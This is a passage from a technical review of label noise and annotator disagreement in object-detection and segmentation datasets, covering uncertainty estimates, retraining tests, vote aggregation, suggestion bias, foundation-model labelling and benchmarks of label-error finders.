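With one label per figure, the training data look the same in all three cases, and the detector learns a score of about 0.6. Labels from a second annotator would show whether the figures are clear to people, and asking the same annotator again would show whether people follow different rules. Even then, someone still has to look at the images, because careless annotators who overlook 40% of clear pedestrians at random would produce the same percentages as the blurs.

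Theory also suggests that one label per item is too few. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) discusses an earlier result that researchers need at least three informative labels per item to work out how often annotators confuse the classes. The paper's own analysis doesn't assume that the labels are informative, and it requires more labels per item. With only one label per item, researchers need an extra assumption, for example that some items are certainly labelled correctly.

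A common way to separate ambiguity from limited data is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same labels but start from different random parameters. The calculation uses the entropy, or spread, of the predictions:

data uncertainty = average entropy of the models' separate predictions

model uncertainty = entropy of their averaged prediction − data uncertainty

If every model gives a 0.5 probability that a figure in an image is a pedestrian, the formula counts all the uncertainty as data (aleatoric) uncertainty. If half the models are certain that it is a pedestrian and half are certain that it isn't, the formula counts all the uncertainty as model (epistemic) uncertainty.

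Neither number isolates the effect of the labels. If annotators followed two different rules, every model may learn to give a score near 0.6, and the formula counts the uncertainty as coming from the image. If all the annotators skipped crouching people, every model gives them a score near zero, so both numbers are small despite the missing labels.

Data uncertainty and model uncertainty are also hard to separate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two estimates are so closely correlated on ImageNet that they hardly measure different things. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the formula that separates them. In an ensemble of N models, the two estimates constrain each other once data uncertainty falls to log(2)/N. With five models and two classes,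 this happens when a typical model assigns about 97% probability to one class. Larger ensembles reduce the problem, but they can't reveal a labelling habit that all their members have learned.

*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) argues that a single predicted distribution can't show whether uncertainty comes from the model or from an ambiguous object. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates these two sources of uncertainty separately for text. Its estimates of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.78 with human disagreement, but only where the data included labels for disagreement.

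### Retraining on different labels

The most direct test is to change the labels and see how much the model changes. It has four steps:

1. Several annotators independently label the same training images, or one team labels them under several rules.
2. Engineers train the same detector several times on each set of labels. They change only the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the images.
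3. They score every trained detector on the same test labels.
4. They compare the spread between label sets with the spread between seeds.

Suppose three annotators label a street dataset and the team trains five detectors on each set. These numbers are invented:

| Training labels | Mean recall over five seeds | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Annotator B | 0.83 | 0.01 |
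| Annotator C | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The three means have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the labels made no difference, the means would vary only because of the seeds, with a standard deviation of about

0.01/√5 = 0.0045

The observed spread is almost seven times as large, which would happen by chance about three times in a million. Subtracting the part due to seeds gives the variance due to labels:

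0.03² − 0.01²/5 = 0.00088

The variance from the random seed in a single training run is 0.01², or 0.0001, so the choice of annotator accounts for about 90% of the total variance. A detector trained on annotator A's labels misses about 200 out of 1,000 pedestrians, and one trained on annotator C's misses about 140.

The test shows clearly that the labels matter, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. With three annotators, the 95% range for the true standard deviation between annotators is about 0.016 to 0.19. More seeds would hardly narrow this range, so a team that already has enough seeds to estimate the seed noise should add annotators before adding more seeds.

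The team should compare the detectors' recall at the same false-alarm rate, because Annotator C may box anything that resembles a person, which would raise both recall and false alarms. It should also check which people in the test images each detector finds. Detectors trained on two annotators' labels could have the same average recall even if one set always finds the man behind the van and the other never does.

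### How many seeds are enough?

Three training runs can understate how much a model's results vary with the random seed. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained a small detector five times, changing only the seed. The first three runs had average precisions of 0.379, 0.382 and 0.385 on medium-sized objects, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The next two scored 0.326 and 0.359, which raised the standard deviation about eightfold, to 0.0245.

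Seed noise also depends on the dataset and the model. *LUMA* (2026), a comparison of segmentation models, retrained five of them with three seeds each. The average standard deviation was 0.49 points on ADE20K and 0.11 on Cityscapes. On COCO, one model had a standard deviation of 0.89 points, while the others ranged from 0.13 to 0.15. A team therefore can't use another project's seed noise as its standard of comparison.

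Retraining with different random seeds misses some of the uncertainty from limited data, because every run uses the same images. To include the rest, engineers can also retrain on different random samples of the images.

### What retraining has found

The closest real example comes from veterinary medicine. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how dangerous a tumour is, but they often disagree about which cells are dividing. In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?*, Wilm, Bertram and colleagues (2020) asked 12 veterinary pathologists to mark these cells in the same 50 images of dog skin tumours. One marked 1,324 cells and another 4,412.

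Wilm and colleagues trained the same detector on the labels of each of 12 pathologists, three times per pathologist. They scored the trained detectors against the cells that at least seven of the pathologists had marked, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. The scores ranged from 0.625 to 0.763, and the middle half spanned 0.038.

The paper doesn't calculate how much of this spread came from the seeds, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea. The researchers trained ten detectors, each on the majority vote of 11 of the 12 pathologists, chosen at random. Any two such groups share at least ten members, so their labels are nearly identical and most of the variation in the detectors' scores should be due to chance. The middle half of those scores spanned only 0.010, which suggests that the labels caused most of the variation between detectors trained on single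 pathologists' labels.

The size of the effect is less certain. The text describes 12 pathologists, but the results table lists 18 sets of individual labels. The test labels came from the same people as the training labels, which favours detectors trained on pathologists who usually vote with the majority. The detector rarely scored much above 0.74, however good its labels were, which may have hidden differences between the better annotators.

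Retraining can also test the effect of a single annotation rule. In Wang's dataset, the boxes for one grape disease mostly cover whole leaves, while those for the other five cover individual spots. Wang shrank only that disease's boxes and trained the detector again. Average precision for the disease fell from 0.76 to 0.46, while the scores for the other five changed no more than they did between training runs with different seeds. On 5,156 images that show other crops and no grapes, false alarms fell by 66%. The team would have rejected the change if it had looked only at average precision on the ordinary test.

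Labelling takes longer than computing in such a test. Penquitt and colleagues recorded how long each step of their relabelling took. At those speeds, one annotator would need roughly 180 hours to find and box everything in KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, and the test needs several annotators. Adapting an already trained detector took them one to two hours on a single graphics processor, so 15 runs would take 15 to 30 hours. A team can save time by relabelling only part of the dataset, though a detector trained on fewer images may be more sensitive to its labels.

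The test misses any error that all the annotators share. It also can't separate differences in interpretation from carelessness unless some annotators label the images twice and the team trains on both sets of labels.

### Comparing predictions with human votes

A cheaper approach is to collect many opinions on the test objects only and check whether the detector is unsure where people are. Suppose 60% of annotators call a figure a pedestrian and 40% a cyclist, while the detector gives the two classes 0.9 and 0.1. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

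(|0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1|)/2 = 0.3

It is 0 if the detector's probabilities match the votes and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their average, here 0.75 and 0.25. If p is the votes, q the prediction and m the average,

distance = √(½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m))

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen–Shannon distance also runs from 0 to 1, and it is about 0.30 in the example. It is stricter than total variation when a detector gives zero probability to a class that people consider possible. If 5% of annotators say "cyclist" and the detector gives that class zero, total variation is 0.05 but Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.16.

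These distances say nothing about objects the detector missed. Penquitt and colleagues therefore combined total variation with recall in a new measure, Average Similarity:

1. Convert each prediction into a probability for every class and for "background".
2. Match predictions to labelled objects by IoU. Compare a matched prediction with the annotators' votes, and an unmatched one with a label of certain background.
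3. Sort the predictions from most to least certain. After each one, calculate the recall so far and the average similarity so far, where similarity is 1 minus total variation.
4. Take the area under the curve of similarity against recall, and average it over the usual IoU thresholds.

The table shows their results on COCO. The distances cover only predictions that matched an object.

| Detector | mAP | Average Similarity | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance |
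|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 52.1 | 55.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| YOLOv8 | 47.8 | 46.6 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| RT-DETR | 47.2 | 49.1 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| YOLO-World | 43.8 | 48.1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.1 | 44.0 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.6 | 35.8 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Faster R-CNN had the second-lowest mAP but came closest to the human votes. Across all six detectors and four datasets, mAP had almost no correlation with total variation distance from those votes (r = −0.02). A team therefore can't assume that the detector with the highest mAP has the uncertainty closest to that of human annotators. But with only 24 results, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.4 and 0.4. Average Similarity had a correlation of −0.58 with the same distance, partly because its formula includes that distance.

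Matched detections also differed from human votes by more than groups of humans differed from each other. When Penquitt and colleagues collected votes on the same objects from two groups, one of which saw a suggested class, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the groups was about 0.1. The only exception was YOLOv8 on KITTI, whose distance from human votes was 0.09, compared with 0.13 between groups of humans. YOLOv8 also had the lowest Average Similarity on that dataset, perhaps because it found mostly easy objects.

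The human reference is a higher standard than a single annotator, because pooling at least 11 votes averages out individual quirks. An annotator who answers "pedestrian" when the group is split 60 to 40 is already 0.4 away from the group in total variation. The result therefore shows that detectors represent uncertainty less well than a group of annotators does.

Some of the gap may come from the conversion in the first step. Many detectors score each class separately and give no probability for background, so Penquitt and colleagues had to adjust the scores and calculate that probability. The method also needs about 17 to 21 seconds of work per object to collect 11 votes. It can't distinguish an ambiguous object from careless voting, and it leaves out objects that nobody marked.

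### Do standard uncertainty estimates notice disagreement?

Estimating label uncertainty from the model alone would be even cheaper, but the standard methods do this poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested two of them on CIFAR-10 after training on one human label per image. Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how far an image lies from the typical example of each class.

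On distorted images, the average entropy of the network with dropout rose from 0.40 with clean training labels to 2.18 with human labels, almost the same as for the plain network. DUQ's entropy rose less, from 0.83 to 1.56, but its accuracy fell more, from 69% to 47%, while the plain network's fell from 75% to 64%.

Zhou and colleagues treat the rise in entropy as a failure, but a model arguably should be less sure when about 40% of the labels it learned from are wrong. A better test is whether its uncertainty rises on the particular images that people disagree about.

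Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, measured how closely the uncertainty of eight image classifiers correlated with human disagreement. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image, and FER+, a set of faces with up to ten votes each on the emotion shown. The correlation for individual models was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight models raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57, which is unsurprising because they had all learned from the same labels.

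On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, people disagreed while all eight models agreed. That figure overstates the problem, because one stray click among 50 votes counts as disagreement. Restricting the analysis to images on which the models were more than 95% confident on average reduced human disagreement by only about a quarter on CIFAR-10H and a third on FER+. This result is more worrying for a safety team, because it means a confidence threshold would let many disputed images through.

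*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) also found no clear correlation, although the correlation improved when the models learned from some of the human votes. None of these experiments tested object detection, which poses a further difficulty because a detector that misses a person completely makes no prediction whose uncertainty could be measured.

### Models that draw several outlines

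In segmentation, separate probabilities for each pixel don't show how the pixels' labels depend on each other. If half of the doctors include a strip of tissue in a tumour and half leave it out, every pixel in the strip gets a probability of 0.5. A radiotherapist can't tell from these values whether the choice is between two clear outlines or the whole edge is vague.

The probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early solution. It adds a short random code to a U-Net, a network widely used for medical images. During training, one helper network takes the scan and one doctor's outline and produces a code for that outline. Another takes only the scan and learns to predict which codes are likely. For a new scan, the model draws several codes at random and produces a complete outline from each. Later models, including some based on the diffusion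 method behind many image generators, use the same idea.

Researchers often score such models with the generalised energy distance, which uses 1 − IoU as the distance between two outlines:

score = 2 × (model to doctors) − (model to model) − (doctors to doctors)

Each bracket is the average distance between outlines drawn at random from the two groups. Suppose two doctors' outlines have an IoU of 0.5. A model that always copies the same doctor scores 2 × 0.25 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.25. A model that copies each doctor half the time scores 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, a perfect score. Both models have the same average overlap with the doctors, so an ordinary IoU or Dice score would not distinguish them.

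These models need several outlines for many of the training images. Four radiologists outlined the lung scans in the 2018 experiments, but few driving datasets could include several outlines per image, because each takes so long to draw. A model trained with one outline per image can still produce varied outlines, but nobody can tell whether the variation reflects disagreement between annotators or the model's own uncertainty. Even several outlines per image won't reveal a mistake that every annotator made, such as overlooking the same tumour.

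### Uncertainty about box position

Label uncertainty in detection is measured least well for box position. Penquitt and colleagues collected votes only on each object's class, because measuring uncertainty in position would have required several independent boxes per object, which they could not afford.

Some detectors predict both a position and a spread for each edge of a bounding box. If they learn from one box per object, the spread combines the effects of blurred edges, careless drawing and different annotation rules. The predicted distribution can also have the wrong shape. If some boxes around half-hidden people stop where the visible part ends and others extend to the hidden feet, a bell curve fitted to the bottom edges peaks between the two positions, where no annotator drew an edge.

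The retraining test can measure uncertainty in position if engineers compare the predicted edges as well as the recall. If detectors trained on two annotators' labels place a pedestrian's feet 3 pixels apart on average, and changing only the random seed moves them by half a pixel, the labels cause most of the difference.

Having several people box the same test objects and comparing the edges takes much less work than retraining. At the speeds recorded for KITTI and Cityscapes, five people could each box the same 500 distant pedestrians in a combined total of about five to eight hours. This would measure the uncertainty in the labels, but only retraining can show how much of it carries over to the detector's predictions.

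## How can annotators be made more consistent?

A team can prevent many differences between annotators before the labels enter the dataset. Adding example images to the labelling rules is the best-tested way to do this and one of the cheapest. Having a second person check the work has helped much less. Collecting several opinions on each object corrects random slips, and software can speed up the work, but neither reliably recovers an object that everyone overlooks.

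### Example images or longer text?

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested three sets of instructions for outlining surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations. They recruited 156 annotators from four labelling companies and 708 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each annotator saw only one set of instructions. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), which used the same instructions, gives their lengths.

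The table shows the median change in severe errors across the five providers, compared with the row above. A severe error is an annotation with an overlap score of zero, such as an outline that misses the instrument completely.

| Instructions | Slides | Words | Change in severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 7 | 168 | – |
| Longer text | 10 | 446 | +0.4% |
| Longer text with pictures | 16 | 961 | −33.9% |

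The longer text, with 278 extra words, covered rare cases and gave counterexamples, but it made no significant difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% to 52%. The version with pictures also had more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. But since adding text alone hadn't helped significantly, the pictures probably explain most of the gain.

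Example pictures helped mainly with difficult images. They did not significantly improve the outline once an annotator had found the instrument, so they seem to help people decide what to mark. This is encouraging for object detection, where the most common error is overlooking an object. The gain could be smaller in street scenes, where a distant figure may be too blurred to identify even with an example.

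Annotators want better instructions. When Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional annotators, poor instructions were the most common cause of problems at work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor images (45%). Instructions for a street dataset could show a cyclist waiting at a red light, a mannequin in a shop window and a man behind a van, each with the correct label and a common wrong one.

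### Numeric limits and matters of judgement

A number is clearer than a word like "relevant", but it only helps if annotators can measure what it refers to, such as an object's height. Even then, if the minimum height is 20 pixels, a one-pixel error can decide whether a 20-pixel person gets a label. The team can avoid this by asking annotators to box everyone above 15 pixels and using software to remove boxes under 20 pixels later. Few annotators will mistake a 20-pixel person for one under 15.

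A higher minimum object size also makes labels look more consistent by leaving out the hard cases. In the COCO relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues, counting only objects at least 25 pixels tall cut the number of missing boxes by 55%, and a 40-pixel limit cut it by 80%, although the original labels were no better. The team should therefore set the limit by what the system has to detect, and accept that annotators will disagree more about small objects.

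Visibility limits are harder to apply because annotators can't measure the hidden part of an object. With the 20% limit in the KITTI MoSeg relabelling, for example, annotators still had to guess. A few broad levels, each with an example picture, would probably work better than an exact percentage.

Splitting a labeling rule into simple questions can show what annotators disagree about. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) asks whether an object is a real human and, separately, whether the person is standing or walking, then multiplies the two shares of "yes" votes. If 90% of annotators say the figure is human and 60% say it is standing or walking, the soft label for "pedestrian" is 0.54. In this example, the annotators disagree mostly about posture, and a clearer rule might resolve that.

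Some cases will remain a matter of judgement. Even after extra votes, a few objects in the relabelled datasets were still tied between "car" and "van" or between "person" and "rider". The rules can at least include an instruction for doubtful cases. A team building an emergency brake might ask annotators to box every possible person and flag the uncertain ones, so that the team can decide later how to use them.

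### Does a second check help?

At labelling companies, an experienced worker usually reviews the annotations and corrects them before delivery. Rädsch and colleagues compared outlines from before and after this review at four companies. When annotators and reviewers had the longer instructions, with or without pictures, review left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. The reviewers removed only a small share of the severe errors.

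One likely reason is that the reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so they could misunderstand the task in the same way. The client's own experts might find more, but the study did not test that. For a team with a fixed budget, the results support improving the instructions before paying for another round of checks.

The choice of provider mattered more than the checks. About 20% of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately careless work submitted for payment, while the companies delivered none. The companies also charged less, at 24.5% to 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk price for the same images.

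### Combining several people's votes

A majority vote works well if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of three people chooses the right class 80% of the time, at least two of them are right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in just 35% of cases, so voting makes the labels worse.

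In *dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), 20 people labelled about 10,500 photographs of animals that are easy to confuse. Individual labels were right 67.3% of the time, and a majority vote of about five people raised accuracy to 80.7%. But voting failed on images that most annotators got wrong.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, gives more weight to reliable annotators by estimating how often each person confuses each pair of classes. Suppose annotator A labels 95% of cyclists and 95% of pedestrians correctly, while B and C each label 40% of cyclists as pedestrians and 90% of pedestrians correctly. If A labels a figure a cyclist and B and C label it a pedestrian, a majority vote would choose pedestrian. If the two classes are equally common, Dawid–Skene would instead give a probability of about 79% that the figure is a cyclist.

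| Annotator | Vote | Probability of this vote for a cyclist | Probability of this vote for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cyclist | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | Pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | Pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| All three | | 0.152 | 0.0405 |

The last row multiplies the probabilities above it. If cyclists and pedestrians are equally common, the probability that the figure is a cyclist is

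0.152 / (0.152 + 0.0405) = 0.79

A majority vote would have produced the label "pedestrian". If pedestrians are four times as common as cyclists, the probability that the object is a cyclist falls to 0.48, so the method also has to estimate how common each class is.

Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so the software begins with the majority vote for each object. It compares each annotator's labels with that result to estimate their error rates, uses those rates to recalculate the class of every object, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This takes a lot of data. To estimate B's 40% error rate to within 10 percentage points, the software needs about 90 cyclists that B has labelled.

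Because the method starts from the majority vote, it can also rate a correct annotator as unreliable. This can happen if most annotators label waiting cyclists as pedestrians and only one follows the rule. A team can reduce this risk by having experts label a few hundred objects and measuring annotators' error rates against the experts' labels. The basic method also assumes that an annotator's error rate is the same for every object of a class, although people make more mistakes with distant figures at night.

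### Combining outlines and boxes

STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation) applies the same idea to outlines, one pixel at a time. It estimates how much of the object each annotator marks and how much of the background each leaves unmarked. Suppose one doctor marks 95% of tumour pixels and two cautious colleagues mark 60%, while all three leave 99% of healthy pixels unmarked. If a tenth of the pixels are tumour, a pixel that only the first doctor marked has a probability of

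(0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4²) / (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99²) = 0.63

of being tumour. STAPLE would include this pixel, and a majority vote would leave it out. But if the two colleagues deliberately outlined only the dense core of the tumour, the doctors were following different rules, and no estimate of their error rates can say which rule the radiotherapist needs.

The usual way to combine several people's boxes is to average the coordinates. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic camera images, averages boxes from three to nine people per image and decides each object's class by vote. Two people's votes already matched the final class for 94.3% of objects, and five people's votes matched it for 98.2%. However, the combined labels omitted about one in six of the objects that experts had boxed.

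Labelling each image several times also leaves less money for new images. *Coping Noisy Annotations in Object Detection with Repeated Labels* summarises experiments from 2023 that compared spending a fixed budget on repeated labels with spending it on new images. Labelling a moderate share of the images more than once did not reduce the detector's performance, even with fewer images for training. A team can therefore afford to label part of a dataset repeatedly, which also lets it measure agreement between annotators.

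### When should a team keep the disagreement?

Averaging works for random slips, such as boxes that are a pixel too wide or too narrow, but not when annotators have seen two reasonable possibilities. A majority vote gives a six-to-five split the same label as a unanimous vote, and the average of a full-body box and a visible-part box follows neither labeling rule.

When annotators disagree about an object, a team can collect more votes to see whether they resolve the disagreement. Penquitt and colleagues collected up to 44 votes on the objects that remained unclear. In KITTI, 44 votes took 101 seconds of work on average, compared with 18 seconds for the standard 11, but fewer than 2% of the boxes needed 44. If the votes are still divided, the team should keep them as a soft label.

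These divisions seem to reflect real doubt. When three experts rated a sample of the KITTI objects, the suggested class had on average 74% of the annotators' votes where the experts thought it was clearly right, 42% where they were unsure and 25% where they thought it was wrong. The soft label for each object is still imprecise. If annotators in general would split evenly on an object, the share from 11 votes has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a result of 0.65 may be chance.

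Teams should also store each person's labels separately, because they can merge them later but can't undo a merge. In the medical images studied in *Who Said What* (2017), two experts agreed only 55.4% of the time, and the same expert repeated their own earlier answer 70.7% of the time. Modelling each expert separately gave better results than training on the consensus or on the share of votes each label received.

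### Do suggested labels bias people?

Annotators label faster when software suggests an answer, but they tend to accept the suggestion, as the votes on COCO's kitchen objects showed. To measure this bias, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 people classify 1,000 random objects from each group without a suggestion, which took about twice as long per answer. The table shows the average share of votes for the class the software would have suggested.

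| Objects | Without suggestion | With suggestion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| COCO vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| COCO people | 88.3% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The correction is based on CleverLabel, a method from Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*. In their data, a suggestion raised its own share of the votes by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. They model the share of people who accept a suggestion as

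A = δ + (0.99 − δ) × p

where p is the share who would have chosen that class unprompted, and δ is the share who would accept it even if nobody would have chosen it. In their user study, δ was about 0.1 for everyday photographs and almost 0.6 for plankton, which are much harder to recognise. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (A − δ) / (0.99 − δ)

If 80% of annotators accept "cyclist" and δ is 0.2, the corrected share is 0.6/0.79, or 0.76.

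For some groups, Penquitt and colleagues used a simpler version that multiplies the suggested class's share of the votes by a fixed factor, then rescales all the shares to add up to 1. With a factor of 0.5, nine votes out of 11 for a suggested class become a share of 0.69 instead of 0.82. A unanimous vote keeps its share of 1, so this version can't correct a suggestion that everyone wrongly accepted.

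The correction works better on averages than on individual objects. In Pascal VOC, it removed more than half of the average bias but brought the soft labels only 7% closer to the unprompted votes, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance. In Cityscapes, the soft labels hardly changed. These figures may be slightly optimistic because they include the objects used to tune the correction.

It makes sense to withhold suggested labels where classes are easy to confuse, and to use them where a test finds no bias. Such a test, with 11 people and 1,000 objects, takes about 12 hours of work at the annotation speeds recorded for KITTI.

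Boxes drawn in advance by software may have a similar effect. For *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), volunteers corrected such boxes in images of Indian traffic. Adjusted boxes made up 1.64% of the annotations, added boxes 1.28% and deleted boxes 6.74%. The software may have been very accurate, or the volunteers may have looked mainly at what it had already drawn. The team could find out which explanation is right by having a few people label a sample from scratch.

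### Showing annotators where the software is unsure

Annotators correct boxes better if they know which ones are doubtful. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct a detector's boxes in KITTI images. Half of the participants saw each box coloured by the detector's uncertainty about the box's position, from blue (low) to red (high).

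People who saw the colours were 7.2% faster, taking 24.8 seconds per image instead of 26.7. Their boxes had an average IoU of 88.98% with carefully redrawn ones, compared with 88.28% for the other group and 86.9% for the uncorrected boxes. They mostly adjusted the doubtful boxes and left the good ones alone, while people without colours did the reverse.

The average gain is small and somewhat uncertain. It lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for the quality of the detector's original boxes, although it remained significant on the medium and difficult images. On the most difficult third, the colours saved about 2.8 seconds per image.

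The colours also carry a risk. People edited the blue boxes less often, so they may skip a box that the detector is confidently wrong about. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest regularly asking annotators to check some of the blue boxes too. The detector also can't colour a person it has missed. When the researchers relabelled the 97 images for the experiment, they added 430 boxes to the original 566, but they scored participants only on objects that already had a box.

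### Can a network label better than people?

*How Much Noise is there in Labels Generated by Humans?* (Nowak, Cyranka and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with ten people who each labelled the same 630 road images. The networks' bounding boxes were closer to the human consensus than those of any single annotator.

Averaging partly explains this result. If each annotator places an edge with a random error of 3 pixels, the average of ten people is typically off by 3/√10, or about 1 pixel. A network that has learned the average position from many annotators will be about 1 pixel from the consensus, while a typical annotator will be about 3 pixels away. The result supports using networks to draw precise boxes. It is weaker evidence for using them to find people, because a network that misses the same person as all ten annotators still matches the consensus.

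Nowak and colleagues therefore also used labels made with several sensors and sequences of images, which contain information that a single photograph lacks. The networks also outperformed people on this test. This is stronger evidence, though networks trained on those datasets could have an advantage from having learned the datasets' labelling rules.

Automatic labelling had reached a similar level for three-dimensional boxes some years earlier. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) found that boxes different people drew around the same object in lidar data had an average IoU of only about 81%, and that automatic boxes were roughly as good. This comparison also left out objects that had no matching box.

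### Labelling with foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on very broad data, so it can label objects in a new dataset without examples, but the quality of its labels varies widely. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) uses SAM 3, a recent version of the outlining program SAM, to label images for training a smaller detector. SAM 3's accuracy differed greatly between types of images. Training it first on a few human labels consistently improved its accuracy, especially on the types where it had been low.

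In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025), a detector trained on a foundation model's labels reached an mAP@50 of 46.6 on KITTI, and adding 10% of the human labels raised this to 58.0. Part of that gain may come from learning KITTI's labelling rules, which the foundation model did not have access to.

The most impressive saving comes from Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*. Their method has four steps:

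1. Grounding DINO proposes boxes in every image and describes each one with a list of numbers.
2. Software links boxes with similar descriptions across the whole dataset.
3. People classify a small number of the boxes, or mark them as background.
4. Each answer spreads to similar boxes, with more weight for closer matches.

Suppose an unlabelled figure receives 0.9 of a vote for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "background" from similar boxes. Its soft label is then 0.75 pedestrian, from a total of only 1.2 votes. A low total shows that the software has few similar examples, so a person should check the figure. A detector trained on such labels, which cost 1% as much as the full human labels, scored 40.5 on COCO, compared with 40.9 for one trained on the human labels.

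Labels with nearly equal scores can still differ in completeness. People can reject a box that Grounding DINO proposes, but they have no box to review when it misses an object. COCO's labels also leave out many small objects, so a test against them can't fully reveal such omissions.

Foundation models also make confident mistakes. *The Label Imitation Game* (Griffin and Corso, 2026) found that a confidence threshold often removes correct labels and keeps wrong ones. Griffin and Corso trained a second network to compare each label with ten good examples of the same class and reject labels that don't match. This raised the F1 score of the worst classes by 28%, and detectors trained on the remaining labels detected up to 27 classes that they had previously missed entirely. However, the second network can't add boxes for objects that the foundation model failed to label.

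A detector trained on a foundation model's labels is likely to learn the model's consistent mistakes, such as missing small, dark figures. *Adapt, Label, Distill* reduces this problem by marking the model's low-confidence boxes as uncertain instead of immediately counting them as background, but this doesn't help with figures that the model didn't box at all.

If the same foundation model also labels the test images, the score will not reflect these errors. A team can save a lot of work by labelling its training images automatically, but people should label the test images without first seeing the model's boxes. Where possible, they should also have information the model did not, such as a thermal image or a later video frame in which the person is closer.

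## What can be done about errors already in a dataset?

Many teams work with labels that someone else made or that they can't afford to redo. They can use software to find suspicious labels, ask people to correct them, or choose a training method that is less affected by errors. All of these have produced large gains in experiments with artificial errors, but the gains on real errors are smaller. No method reliably recovers a kind of object that both the annotators and the detector overlook.

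### How do error finders score a label?

Error finders compare the labels with a detector's predictions. The simplest method lists every detection that matches no label, ranked by confidence, for a person to check. If the detector predicts a pedestrian behind a van with a confidence of 0.9 and nobody boxed one there, that detection goes near the top of the list. Three better-known methods use more information.

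Loss inspection uses the same loss as training. Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, start from a detector with two stages, one that proposes regions and one that classifies them. For each candidate box, their software adds up four numbers:

score = class loss + box loss (first stage) + class loss + box loss (second stage)

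A high total means the detector's predictions differ greatly from the labels. The unlabelled man raises the first stage's class loss, because the detector finds an object where there is no label. A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian raises the second stage's class loss, and a badly drawn box raises the box losses. The software also adds every existing label to the candidates, because it could otherwise miss a box around empty road, where the detector proposes nothing.

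ObjectLab gives separate scores for an overlooked object, a badly placed box and a swapped class. As published, it looks for overlooked objects only among detections with a confidence above 0.95. It has no score for a bogus box.

MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether each of a detector's detections matches a label with an IoU of at least 0.5, based on properties such as the detection's confidence and size. If the second model gives a detection a high probability of matching a label but no label matches, MetaDetect reports a likely label error.

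### The 2026 benchmark on real errors

Penquitt and colleagues tested these methods on the errors they had found by relabelling COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes. A flagged box counted as a hit if it had an IoU of at least 0.1 with a known error, since a reviewer needs only a rough location. The table shows the highest F1 across cut-offs, in percent.

| Method | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
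|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of unmatched detections | 59.3 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| ObjectLab | 36.9 | 30.8 | 25.7 | 29.7 |
| MetaDetect | 24.3 | 31.1 | 36.1 | 28.1 |
| Loss inspection | 22.9 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 26.0 |

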